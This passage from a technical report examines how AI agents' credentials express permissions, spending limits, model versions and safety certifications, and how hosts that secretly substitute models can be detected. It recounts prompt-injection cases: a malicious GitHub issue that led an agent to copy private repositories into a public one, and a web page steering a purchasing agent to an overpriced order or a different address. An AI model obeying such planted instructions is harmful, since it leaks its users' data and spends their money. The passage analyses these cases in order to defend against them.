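|---|---|---|
| OAuth scope | `orders.create` | No quantity or price |
| Structured authorization details | The action, the shop, ten boxes, $400 | Each service may define different fields |
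| Action list | `shop.orders.create` | No quantity or price |
| Stated purpose | "Restock the office with printer paper" | Software can't reliably enforce it |
| Signed payment mandate | The permitted shop, goods and amount, with Dana's signature | Covers only purchases, and the shop and payment companies must support it |

A service could create a separate scope for every case, such as `orders.create.10boxes.400usd`, but the list would soon become unmanageable. RFC 9396, a 2023 addition to OAuth, lets the agent request a structured object instead:

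```json
{
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "https://shop.example/paper_order",
    "locations": ["https://orders.shop.example"],
    "actions": ["create"],
    "max_boxes": 10,
    "max_total": { "amount": "400.00", "currency": "USD" }
  }]
}
```

The `type` value determines which other fields the object may contain. The standard defines `locations` and `actions` as common fields, while this shop invented `max_boxes` and `max_total`. An authorization server must reject a type it doesn't recognize, so it can't approve the order while ignoring the limit. But another shop may describe the same limit differently, so an agent that buys from fifty shops may have to support fifty formats.

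In Sharif's draft, an action list contains entries such as `payments.transfer.initiate`, which combines a domain, a resource and an action. A service must not allow the agent more than the list permits, but can allow less. The list applies to one agent, while an OAuth scope applies to the client application, which may be a platform with thousands of agents. A per-agent list is an advantage if the platform's scope is broad, but the entries still need separate limits on amounts. AAE, a draft that the IETF (2026) posted in September, keeps the permitted actions, the constraints and the period of validity in separate blocks.

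Nagabhushanaradhya recommends a `delegation_purpose` claim, which describes in words why the principal delegated authority. It could help an investigator see that an order for wine had nothing to do with restocking paper. It is less useful to the shop at the time of the order, because "restock the office" could mean buying ten boxes or a thousand. Kasselman and colleagues likewise expect an agent to start with a mission in ordinary language, but somebody has to translate it into specific permissions before the agent requests access, and their draft doesn't cover how to do that.

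### Signed payment mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has the most detailed permissions of these formats. A signed checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and the shop checks it. A separate signed payment mandate covers how the agent pays, and it goes to the companies that supply the payment credential and process the payment.

If Dana is present, the shop first signs a description of the purchase, including the goods and the price. She reviews it on a trusted screen and approves both mandates, which each contain a hash of the description. If the agent or the shop later changes the price, the hash no longer matches. AP2 calls these mandates "closed" because they apply to one purchase.

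If Dana won't be present, she signs open mandates in advance. These contain her constraints and the agent's public key, and should expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds suitable paper, it signs the closed mandates with its own key. The shop and the payment companies check both signatures and whether the purchase satisfies Dana's constraints.

AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. The trusted screen must not use a language model, and ordinary software has to check the mandates, so a persuasive product description can't influence whether they are accepted. Anyone who defines a new type of constraint must specify its fields and exactly how to evaluate it. By comparison, each issuer can choose what goes in Nagabhushanaradhya's `delegation_constraints` object.

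AP2's rule against reusing an open mandate depends on the agent obeying it. The agent must not present the mandate again unless it has received a signed rejection of its previous attempt, which is meant to stop it from approving several purchases with a mandate for one. A hijacked agent could ignore this rule and show the mandate to two shops, neither of which would know about the other. The company that supplies the payment credential is better placed to notice the reuse, provided the agent uses the same company for both purchases.

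Verifiable Intent, a similar scheme, comes from Mastercard and Google, according to the FIDO Alliance. It combines the customer's verified identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one signed record, and requires a biometric step such as a fingerprint. Mastercard released the specification as open source in March 2026. The project that publishes it, agent-intent, describes two modes much like AP2's. In immediate mode, the user confirms the final values and the agent only forwards them. In autonomous mode, the user's mandate includes the agent's key, and the agent adds a signed layer with the purchase it chose.

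Verifiable Intent also separates constraints on the checkout from constraints on the payment. Another draft from the IETF's site lists permitted merchants and goods as checkout constraints, and permitted payees, amount ranges, budgets and recurring payments as payment constraints. With the two kept separate, the $400 limit on Dana's agent could be shown only to the payment companies, so the shop couldn't use it to raise a $250 price to $399.

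Neither kind of mandate covers every case. Version 0.2 of AP2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so Dana's two agents would need another way to record who authorised whom.

### Capability and permission

A capability is something the agent can do, and a permission is something it is allowed to do. Dana's agent may have a tool for transferring money but no permission to use it on the company's account. It may also have permission to negotiate a contract in Finnish but do it badly.

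Specifications often mix up what an agent can do with what it is authorised to do. Nagabhushanaradhya and Sharif both define a claim called `agent_capabilities`, but Nagabhushanaradhya uses it for what the agent can do, and Sharif for the actions it is authorised to perform. Suppose an issuer follows Nagabhushanaradhya and includes `payments.transfer.initiate` because the agent's software supports transfers. A bank that follows Sharif would take this as authority to move money.

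The opposite mistake is less dangerous but can still cause harm. A company that needs its tax return prepared might see `tax.return.prepare` in an agent's list and conclude that the agent is competent. Under Sharif's definition, the entry means only that somebody has allowed the agent to do the work. Computer security has long used "capability" in a third sense, for a token that itself gives its holder access to something.

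An issuer should state an agent's permissions and capabilities in separate claims with different names, because testing can establish a capability, but a permission depends on who granted it. A service should never grant access just because an agent is capable of using it. It may reasonably refuse an agent that lacks a necessary capability, as the database in Huang and colleagues' example did when it required a suitable connector.

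### A spend limit without a currency

A clearly named permission claim can still leave out something essential. Sharif's `agent_spend_limit` is the largest amount an agent may spend in a single transaction, but it doesn't include the currency. Its value is a whole number of the currency's smallest units. The draft's example, `25000`, would be £250 if the currency were pounds. In yen, which has no smaller unit in use, it would be ¥25,000, a much smaller sum.

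The service has to work out the currency from context, such as its own settings or another claim, and must refuse financial transactions if the currency is ambiguous. This rule would help a service that detects the ambiguity, but many won't. If a Japanese company sets a limit of ¥25,000 for its agent, a British shop whose settings assume pounds would allow £250 without detecting any ambiguity.

The limit also applies to each transaction separately, so an agent that placed one £250 order a minute could spend £15,000 during the one-hour lifetime that Sharif recommends for ordinary tokens. Even in the five minutes recommended for financial transactions, it could spend £1,250. The definition also does not specify whether the amount includes tax and delivery.

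A better claim would include a currency code, a limit for each order, a total spending limit for a stated period, and whether tax and delivery count toward these limits. One shop can't track total spending if the agent also buys elsewhere, so the authorization server or the payment company would have to. If nobody tracks it, the total limit is no more enforceable than a stated purpose.

### Standing permissions or a grant for each task

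An issuer can put permissions in the credential that identifies the agent. Alternatively, an authorization server can issue them separately for each task.

Permissions in the identity credential are simpler to use because the agent needs only one credential and nobody has to approve anything when it starts work. This suits an agent that checks stock levels every night. Microsoft Entra has a similar pattern for agents acting on their own. An administrator assigns permissions to the agent in advance, and they appear in each token. Microsoft's sample token for this pattern is valid for just over eight hours.

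An agent may keep its identity for months while its tasks change every few minutes. If one credential covers both, it has to include every permission the agent might need, and a hijacked agent can use them all. Each service may also learn what the agent can do elsewhere, unless the issuer filters the permissions for each recipient, as Sharif recommends.

Ganesan describes a 2025 case that shows the risk. Somebody posted a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository. An agent that read the issue followed its instructions, copied material from the user's private repositories, and published it in the public one. The agent could do this because its single token covered every repository the user could reach. A token for only the public repository would not have let it read the others.

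Separate grants can be much narrower. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that agents request only the permissions a task needs. They also recommend that a large service exchange the agent's token for a transaction token before passing a request between its internal systems. The transaction token is tied to one transaction and can include the amount, so a thief who finds it in a log can't use it to approve a larger payment. The AAE draft mentions a system by the company Terminal 3 in which a person gives the agent a new credential before each cycle of work. The credential specifies a maximum amount and which records the agent may open.

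Requesting a grant for each task adds work at the start. The authorization server has to be available, and the agent has to identify in advance what permissions it will need. If a person must approve each grant, they may start approving requests without reading them. Ganesan acknowledges this risk and says user studies are needed to find out whether people review such prompts carefully.

Many tools also don't support OAuth. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Of these, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Without OAuth, an agent may have no way to get a token for one task.

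A separate grant for each task is the better default for anything that spends money, changes records or reads private data. The identity credential could still set an upper limit, as long as the service allows only what both the limit and the grant permit. Standing permissions are reasonable for a routine job if they are few and the agent can't do much damage with them.

### Misuse of a valid permission

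A limit like the one that would have protected Sarah's miles works even if someone hijacks the agent, but the attacker can still use whatever the permission allows. Ganesan expects that a mandate limited to named repositories would have contained the GitHub attack but not completely blocked it. This judgement is based on reports of the incident, not a test. If the mandate had named both a public and a private repository, the agent might still have copied material from one to the other.

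In Dana's case, an attacker could use a web page to persuade the agent to buy ten boxes at $39.90 each when equally good paper costs $25. The total is $399, so the order satisfies every constraint, and Dana's company loses $149. The agent could also have the paper delivered to the attacker, unless the mandate specifies the address. Dana could add constraints on the address, the brand and the price per box, but she can't foresee everything, and each added constraint makes the shop more likely to refuse an order she wants.

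Asking her to approve the final order would catch more of these problems. But her approval shows only that she accepted what was on the screen, and she might not notice a wrong address. In a dispute, AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what she and the other parties saw, but neither they nor Verifiable Intent can establish what she intended.

How much this matters depends on whether the service can undo the action. If the shop accepts returns, a $400 limit may be enough protection. If the bank can't reverse the payment, it has good reason to confirm the payee and the amount with Dana, even when the agent's credential permits the transfer.

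## Stating which model and version the agent runs

The model that Dana's agent runs partly determines how easily a malicious web page can trick the agent into placing a bad order. The shop doesn't see which model that is, so some proposals put its name in the credential. Nagabhushanaradhya requires this claim, McGuinness makes it optional, and Carleton's sample token omits it.

### Minimum versions, recalls and investigations

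A model claim lets a service require a minimum version. In McGuinness's worked example, a project tracker lets an agent edit issues only if the model version in its token is 7 or later. An agent with an older version can still read them. The tracker also logs the model and version, recording that Alice's agent updated issue 4711 while running version 7.3 of a model called atlas.

The claim could also help shops respond to a fault in a particular version. Suppose Larch, which trained the model behind Dana's agent, finds that M-4.1 tends to obey instructions hidden in product descriptions, and fixes the fault in M-4.2. Some operators will take weeks to upgrade. Until they do, a shop that knows each agent's version could ask for confirmation of orders from M-4.1 agents and let the rest through. Larch can warn its own customers, but it doesn't know which shops their agents use.

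An investigator might also find the same fault by starting from the bad orders. If M-4.1 agents place a third of all orders but nine in ten of the bad ones, the model is worth investigating. This comparison requires the version for good orders as well as bad ones, so somebody has to record it routinely.

### What a model's name leaves out

Suppose two agents both run M-4.2. One can order up to $400 of paper and is prompted to ask Dana about anything unusual. The other has a company card, a tool that runs any program, and a prompt to finish every task without bothering anyone. Their model claims are identical. A rule that requires a minimum model version would admit the second agent and might turn away a harmless one that runs an older model.

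Version numbers also can't be compared across developers. Version 7 of atlas isn't necessarily safer than M-4.2, and a newer version of the same model can be worse at some tasks. McGuinness's draft has no registry of model names, so each service has to agree on them with the attester. A service whose visitors run twenty different models would need a minimum version for each, and someone would have to keep the list current.

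The claim also reveals business details. McGuinness warns that every service receiving it learns which model the platform uses and, over time, how quickly the platform upgrades. A supplier negotiating with Dana's agent could look up that version's known weaknesses, and the owner of a malicious website could use them to choose an attack. McGuinness therefore has the authorization server pass on only the details that its policy requires.

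### When an agent uses several models

Dana's agent might use M-4.2 to plan its work, a small model to summarise web pages, and the older M-3 whenever M-4.2 is overloaded. McGuinness defines `agent_model` as the primary model in the agent's configuration, and allows the agent to send individual operations to other models. A token can therefore correctly name M-4.2 even when M-3 placed the order. If a hostile page causes the small model to write a false summary, M-4.2 may act on it, so requiring a minimum version of M-4 gives only partial protection.

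Listing every model the agent may use would be more complete, but it would reveal more, and the service would have to judge the agent by the weakest model on the list. An investigator would prefer to know which model chose each action. A token can't contain that, because the authorization server issues it before the agent acts, so the platform should record it in its log.

A second agent's own token carries its own model claim. In McGuinness's example, the atlas agent passes a summarising job to an agent that runs a smaller model called scout. The new token lists scout 2.0 as the second agent's model. It also identifies the first agent but not that agent's model, so the tracker would have to look that up in its earlier records.

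Even a single name can be ambiguous. If Larch always uses "M-4" for its latest version, the name may refer to different models in June and July. A useful claim identifies a version that the developer has promised not to change.

### A name, a configuration hash or a parameter hash

A name and version are easy to read and to use in a rule, but they are labels that somebody has to keep up to date. Two proposals instead use a hash, which changes automatically when its input changes.

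Goswami (2026), in *Secure Intent Protocol*, a draft from June that also goes by the name Agentic JWT, hashes the agent's configuration:

1. The operator registers the agent's identifier, prompt and tools with the authorization server. It can add settings such as the model's name and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. The server computes a SHA-256 hash of all this and stores it.
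2. Before each token request, a software library inside the agent's program computes the hash again from the current configuration.
3. The server compares the two hashes and refuses to issue a token if they differ. After any change, the operator has to register the agent again.

The hash covers the prompt and tools, which a model's name leaves out. In Goswami's own implementation, it added only about 4.3% to the work of issuing a token. By default, the hash includes a tool's name, description and parameters but not its code, so a tool called `create_order` could start sending orders to a different company without changing the hash. An optional "deep" hash includes the code.

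A more serious weakness is that the agent's side computes the hash. A compromised program could run any configuration and send the registered hash, which any service can read in the agent's earlier tokens. Goswami lists a tampered library among the threats and proposes to verify the library cryptographically, but the hash is then only as trustworthy as that check.

The hash is also hard for a shop to interpret. The shop can use it to check that the agent has the same configuration as last week, but not whether the prompt is sensible. Correcting a single word in the prompt changes the hash as completely as switching models. Mismatches can also be false alarms. According to Goswami, the most common cause of mismatches is that the two sides tidy up the prompt's spaces and line breaks differently before hashing it.

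Huang and colleagues propose a hash of the model's core parameters, the numbers it learned in training, together with the software version. They recommend the SHA-3 family of hash functions. Such a hash would expose an update that the developer made without changing the model's name, or a compressed copy, which stores each parameter less precisely to save money.

A change that alters a model's parameter hash may hardly matter. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the open model Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on a broad test of knowledge and a compressed copy scored 77.84%, though the two would have entirely different parameter hashes. A dangerous new prompt, by contrast, would leave the hash unchanged.

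The table shows which changes each form can detect, assuming that somebody honestly computes it from what is actually running.

| Change | Name and version | Configuration hash | Parameter hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator replaces M-4.2 with M-3 | Yes | Yes, if the settings include the model's name | Yes |
| The developer updates the model but keeps its name and version | No | No | Yes |
| The host uses a compressed copy | No | No | Yes |
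| The operator rewrites the prompt | No | Yes | No |
| A tool's code changes but its description doesn't | No | Only with the deep option | No |
| The operator raises the temperature | No | Yes, if the settings include it | No |

Anyone who knows the parameter hash of M-4.2 can put it in a credential for an agent that runs M-3, so the hash alone doesn't prove which model the agent runs. Otsuka and colleagues make the same point about model cards, in which developers describe a model's training and test results. A model card offers no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one it describes.

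### How the claim goes out of date

Like a sanctions result, a model claim can be out of date even in a new token. In McGuinness's design, the attester first signs evidence about the agent, and the agent then uses this evidence to get an access token. Suppose the evidence is valid for 24 hours and the token for one hour:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The attester signs evidence that the agent runs M-4.2 |
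| Monday 09:01 | The platform switches the agent to M-3 |
| Tuesday 08:59 | The agent uses the old evidence to get a token, which names M-4.2 |
| Tuesday 09:59 | The token expires |

For 24 hours and 58 minutes after the switch, the agent can present a valid credential that names the wrong model. This period can last at most the lifetime of the evidence plus the lifetime of the token, here 25 hours. McGuinness notes that some attesters' evidence lasts for hours or days. In his example, the evidence lasts five minutes and the token thirty, so the maximum would be 35 minutes.

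His draft forbids what the platform did in this case. After the agent's primary model changes, the attester must issue new evidence before the agent gets any more tokens. If the attester complies, the only outdated tokens are those the agent already had, and they expire within an hour.

But the authorization server can't tell from the messages it receives whether the attester has obeyed. On Tuesday morning the old evidence still has a valid signature and hasn't expired, and the agent can give new proof that it holds the right key, even though the attester's statement about the model is a day old.

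Refresh tokens can make the delay much longer. An agent uses one to get a new access token without repeating the whole process. If the authorization server doesn't require new evidence, it copies the model's name from its original record. With a refresh token that lasts 30 days, the agent could still present the name M-4.2 a month after the switch.

McGuinness recommends short-lived evidence, new evidence at every refresh, and access tokens whose lifetimes are short compared with the time between upgrades. These measures work if the attester knows which model is running, but it may not know when the platform rents its model from another company.

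### Hosts that substitute another model

A company that sells access to an expensive model can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 without documenting where they send the requests. These resellers often serve countries where the official service is unavailable. The study identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers.

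Researchers tested three model resellers in detail, with eight models each. Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its answers to selected questions, and another three deviated substantially from the official model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers.

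Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint match supports a conclusion about the model but doesn't prove it. The resellers they studied are also an unusual group, since individuals who disclose little about themselves run 15 of the 17. More conventional hosts have also raised suspicions. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier audit of 31 commercial services offering Llama models, which found that 11 gave answers measurably different from the reference model's.

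### Asking the model for its name

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked several open models such questions, 500 times each. The answers gave the model's family and developer, but not its size or whether it was a compressed copy. When asked directly for those details, the models were right less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction identifying a model as Meta's LLaMA generally changed its answer.

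Later models were better at identifying their model family, but not their exact name. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its actual model name. The family alone is not enough to check whether an agent meets a minimum-version rule.

Some models also identify themselves as a competitor's, which *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists as one of several kinds of identity confusion. In tests for *STEMMA* (2026), models that named the wrong company mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A cheap substitute might therefore identify itself as a famous company's model even if nobody instructed it to.

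A further problem with agents is that the question and the answer pass through the agent's software, which could write the answer itself.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

An auditor can instead compare a host's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model, but can't expect them to be identical. Cai and colleagues turned off the randomness and sent 100 prompts to open models through several hosts and to their own copies. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

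Statistical comparison works better, but it still misses some substitutions. Cai and colleagues found that classifiers that can often tell two different models apart did no better than guessing at distinguishing a model from its compressed copy. They also tried Model Equality Testing, the method used in the Llama audit, to compare two collections of answers. It did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from a compressed copy.

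Some hosts also return the probability that the model gave to each token, or piece of a word. These probabilities reveal more about the model than the text does, and Cai and colleagues rate comparing them as the strongest software method. But the auditor needs its own copy of the model, and in March 2025, four of the 11 hosts they surveyed didn't return the probabilities.

In *API-TAIL* (2026), the company TokenRhythm Technologies presents a test for partial substitution that needs only the text. It relies on the fact that an honest host's settings make all the answers somewhat more or less predictable, whereas occasional substitution makes a few of them very odd. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and gives each answer a score:

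*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*²

Here *s* measures how surprising a token is under the model, *H* is the expected value of *s* under the model, and *σ*² is its variance. The sums run over all the tokens in the answer. The auditor then finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero, which removes most of the effect of the host's settings. It counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the host if there are more than an honest host would be likely to produce.

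An audit takes 200 requests, less than $0.16 in fees and two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Across 26 services that appeared honest, the false alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's platform. The test never detected that substitute when it wrote 10% of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time when it wrote a quarter of them.

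The chance that a flagged host is cheating depends on how common cheating is. Suppose one host in 20 substitutes 10% of its answers. In the experiments with Google's Gemma and ordinary user settings, the test caught every such host but had a false alarm rate of up to 6.9%. At that rate, only about 43% of the flagged hosts would be cheating. With Alibaba's Qwen and its main substitute, the test caught 69% and had a false alarm rate of at most 0.2%, so about 95% of the flagged hosts would be cheating. A platform should investigate a flagged host before accusing it.

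Wang and colleagues look at which tools a model chooses, which works even when the host returns only the agent's actions and no text. They give the model 20 tasks, each with several equally suitable tools, such as calendars from different companies, and repeat each task 50 times. Models have fairly stable preferences among such tools. The auditor calculates how often the suspect and the trusted copy choose each tool, then adds up the squared differences. The auditor then shuffles the results between the two at random to see how large a total could arise by chance.

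The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and gave no false positives in 36 comparisons of a model with itself. It needs 1,000 requests, which typically cost less than $1. When Wang and colleagues added hidden instructions to an unchanged model, as a host might, the test wrongly indicated a different model in one of 15 trials, compared with ten for Model Equality Testing and eight for another text-based test. Some of the 11 suspicious Llama services may therefore have had unusual instructions rather than a substitute model.

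This test has more difficulty detecting a service that sends only some requests to a different model. When GPT-4o answered half the requests and the cheaper GPT-4o mini the other half, the service passed. *API-TAIL* can detect much smaller proportions of substituted requests, but only for models whose parameters are public. Wang and colleagues' method also works for a reseller of a closed model, because the auditor can use the developer's official service as the trusted copy. Neither method can show from outside that the official service runs the version it advertises.

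Dana's shop can't use any of these tests because it receives orders from her agent and has no way to send the model 200 prompts. The platform can test its host, and the credential could include the date and method of the test to support the model claim. A host that recognises the test prompts could still answer them with the genuine model and use the substitute for everything else, so the platform should keep its prompts private and change them often.

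### Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs

Hardware attestation can also cover the model if the host runs it inside the processor's protected area and the measurement includes the parameters. This makes a parameter hash much more useful, because the evidence ties the hash to a model that is actually running.

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown from protection with a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 processor. The first token of an answer took 9% longer with one request at a time and 16% longer with 64 at once. Total output fell by 15% with one request but by less than 3% with 64, which is closer to how a busy host works. The slowdown is therefore a smaller obstacle than adoption. The host needs suitable hardware and must agree to provide the evidence, the software that runs the model must be open to inspection, and somebody must publish reliable hashes.

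The platform must also confirm that the agent's requests go to the server that the hardware measured. In McGuinness's draft, the authorization server receives the hardware evidence but doesn't forward it in full. A shop would have to rely on that server to check that the evidence covers the model and not just the agent's program.

A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip's manufacturer. The host could use one to show that a particular set of parameters produced an answer, without revealing the parameters. But Cai and colleagues found that such proofs still require substantial extra computation for large models, so they don't yet suit an agent that makes thousands of routine calls.

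### Which services should ask for the model

Dana's shop shouldn't require the claim, because her $400 limit applies whichever model the agent runs, and the shop can't check the platform's answer. A website that manages traffic and a bank that confirms each payment with the account holder don't need it either.

A recall is a reasonable exception. The shop could start asking for the version when Larch announces the fault, and stop when most operators have upgraded. The platform's unverified statement would usually be enough, because the aim is to find honest operators with a faulty model. Some might still give a false version to avoid the extra confirmation. The temptation to lie is greater under a permanent rule that gives newer models more access, so such a rule needs stronger evidence of the version.

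An employer's internal API can reasonably require the exact version and a configuration hash. Self-attestation is adequate for the configuration because the employer controls the agent's settings and can check them against its own records. The evidence should expire within minutes, and the employer should periodically test any outside host.

The strictest requirement suits a service that may rely only on a particular tested model. For example, a hospital that has approved one version to propose changes to prescriptions should ask for a parameter hash with hardware attestation from the server that runs the model, and a configuration hash that it can check independently. If the host can't provide this evidence, the hospital would do better to run the model itself than to accept the model's name alone.

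The platform should log each action's model, version and configuration hash under the agent's instance identifier for later investigations, and keep the log for as long as someone might dispute an order.

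## Adding safety certifications, capability results and trust scores

Knowing that an agent runs M-4.2 helps a service only if somebody has found out how M-4.2 behaves. Some proposals put those findings in the credential, as a certificate, a test result or a score. Dana's shop, for example, might relax its checks if it had good evidence that her agent rarely obeys instructions hidden in product descriptions.

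### What a certification claim has to contain

Suppose the agent's token contains the claim `safety_certified: true`. This could mean that a laboratory tested M-4.2 on its own, that a laboratory tested the finished agent with its prompt and tools, or that an auditor reviewed procedures at Quill, the company that wrote the agent's program. All three are worth knowing, but only the second is a test of the agent that will place the order.

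A usable claim has six parts. The values here are invented.

| Part | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Quill's purchasing agent with M-4.2, identified by a configuration hash | The test may have been of a different agent, or only of the model |
| Tester | Example Labs Ltd | The shop can't judge whether the tester is competent or independent |
| Test | Example Injection Test, version 3.1 | An older, easier version may have produced the result |
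| Result | 6 of 500 attacks succeeded | "Passed" may refer to a very low pass mark |
| Date | 12 November 2026 | A two-year-old result looks like a new one |
| Limits | Void after 12 February 2027, or if the model, tools or permissions change | The claim outlives the agent it describes |

The result should include the number of attempts. An agent that resists all 100 attacks in a test could still have a true failure rate of almost 3%, because an agent with that rate would resist all 100 about one time in 20. If it resists all 1,000 attacks in a larger test, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. Neither figure covers kinds of attack that the tester didn't try.

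A recent security assessment shows that companies can provide this much detail. According to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*, the security firm NCC Group evaluated 72 claims about version 26.2 of FIOR's gateway, using a method from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The published report lists no unmet claims and one area of doubt, about accessibility. The gateway controls agents but is not one itself, which makes it easier to test. Still, a buyer can see exactly what NCC Group assessed and look up the doubtful point.

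### AgentDID's rating of 0.785

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting benchmark results in an agent's credential. The issuer first sends test queries to each tool the agent claims to have, to check whether the agent can use it. The issuer then runs standard benchmarks for the agent's declared field and signs the results.

Their sample credential gives an agent 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a collection of tasks for AI agents. It also contains four sub-scores: 0.82 for planning, 0.75 for using a web shop, 0.68 for operating a computer system and 0.89 for lateral thinking. The overall rating is their plain average:

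(0.82 + 0.75 + 0.68 + 0.89) / 4 = 0.785

The sub-scores are more useful than the average. A company that wants an agent to manage its servers would care most about the 0.68. An agent that scored 1.00 on three parts and 0.14 on operating a computer would have the same average but be useless for the job.

The sample also includes the benchmark's version and a link to the full test report, both of which are worth copying. But it has no test date, model, list of tools or expiry date. The rating is attached to the agent's permanent identifier, so an operator could replace the model the next day and keep the 0.785 rating. Xu and colleagues tell the recipient to check that a credential is still within its validity period, but their sample doesn't specify one.

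A hash of the test data is meant to show which questions the agent answered. In the sample, the hash begins with `e3b0c44`, as does the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. It is presumably a placeholder, but a service that checked only whether the field was filled in would accept it.

Because such credentials are static, Xu and colleagues add a test for when two agents meet. One agent might ask the other to summarise a new piece of text, look up the date and compute a hash within a time limit. Passing shows that the other agent is running and can use those tools, but a much weaker model could pass too, so the test doesn't show that the agent would still score 0.785.

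### Why one issuer's 72 isn't another's

Sharif's draft proposes a more general measure, a trust score from 0 to 100 intended to show how trustworthy the agent's behaviour is. Each issuer decides how to calculate the score, and may consider how long and how consistently the agent has operated, its completed and disputed transactions, how it proved its identity, its sanctions status, and whether it has kept to usage limits. The draft recommends that issuers publish their method but doesn't require it.

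Suppose two issuers score an agent only on the evidence of its identity and on its record, each out of 100. Issuer A weights identity at 80% and the record at 20%, while Issuer B does the reverse.

| Agent | Identity evidence | Record | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started today, with a well-protected key | 90 | 0 | 72 | 18 |
| Two years of mostly good orders, with a weaker key | 40 | 80 | 48 | 72 |

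A gives a score of 72 to an agent with no history, and B gives the same score to one with a long and mostly good history. Both issuers have calculated correctly, but a shop that accepts any agent scoring at least 60 would admit the new agent if A issued its credential and refuse it if B did.

Agreeing on the weights wouldn't fully solve this. An issuer can count only the disputes it hears about, so one that never asks shops for complaints will mostly see records with no disputes.

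The draft describes its five trust levels, L0 to L4, by how an agent proved its identity, which doesn't show how the agent behaves. But each level also corresponds to a range of scores, with L3 covering 60 to 79, and a service must reject a token whose score and level don't match. If an agent signs a random value with its private key, the issuer must give it at least L3, so any score in the token has to be at least 60. In the draft's sample policy, 60 is also enough to transfer money. A new agent that has never completed a transaction could therefore qualify by proving that it holds a key.

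The sample token unintentionally illustrates this. Its agent has a score of 72, but the token was issued in the same second the agent was created, so the agent had no record when it got the score. Sharif suggests that services compare an agent's score with its creation time and look more closely at new agents with unexpectedly high scores, which would probably include the sample agent.

The draft tells services to accept scores only from issuers they have explicitly decided to trust. This keeps out scores from unknown companies but doesn't make scores from two trusted companies comparable. McGuinness declined to define an assurance-tier claim partly because it would make one party's judgement look like a fact, and a trust score has the same problem.

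A score could be useful if it predicted something specific. Suppose A found that 0.4% of orders from agents scoring 70 to 75 turned out to be unauthorised, while B found 3%. A service that can tolerate at most 1% could then accept A's agents in that range and refuse B's. Without such figures, the service would learn more from the underlying facts, such as the agent's age and how many of its orders were completed or disputed, and could weigh them itself.

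### The case for certifying behaviour

Behaviour certificates could still be useful despite the faults in these two examples. Chan and colleagues argue that they could influence operators even where no law requires them. Browsers warn people about websites without encrypted connections, and agents could get similar warnings against dealing with agents that lack certain safeguards. An operator whose agent kept being turned away would have a reason to add those safeguards.

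Certificates could also help after something goes wrong. If an auditor certified that a malicious web page had hijacked Dana's agent, the shop might have grounds to cancel the order. Chan and colleagues expect the most demand for certificates from governments, healthcare and other regulated fields, and from parties to high-stakes negotiations.

An alternative is to certify the companies involved. For instance, a cloud provider could show that it runs only agents that have passed a safety test. But Chan and colleagues point out that this would achieve little if many people modified agents and ran them elsewhere.

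They warn that a certificate for a property nobody can verify would create a false sense of security. Claims about future behaviour may also become less reliable the longer an agent runs. For example, an agent with a memory can start to behave differently because of what it has read, even if nobody has changed its model, prompt or tools.

An international report on AI safety priorities, which followed a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, recommends that model developers announce changes that call for a new attestation, such as further training or a capability upgrade. It recommends that organisations that deploy agents then renew the agents' credentials. This requires the developer's notice to reach everyone who has deployed the model, and an operator who rents it through a reseller may never receive the notice.

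The Box Commons, a trade association still being formed, argues in its *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) that an agent should need a behaviour certificate before it may act in sensitive settings. It adds that a change to the agent's model, prompt, tools or safety controls might require a new certificate. The association wants to develop certification standards for agents, so it would benefit from such a rule, but it is right about which changes matter.

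### Certification schemes in 2026

The most developed scheme specifically for agents is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. It has more than 50 controls, covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Schellman (2026), its first authorised auditor, says that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence and reports on it. The British Standards Institution also offers the certification, which its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes as combining adversarial testing with a structured audit.

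In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser notes that the standard does not define an AI agent, so vendors can choose what to submit as one and which of its tools and data flows the audit covers. He adds that in some of the safety and society categories, vendors can satisfy a requirement with documents alone. He therefore advises buyers to find out which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered. A claim reading only "AIUC-1 certified" would omit these details.

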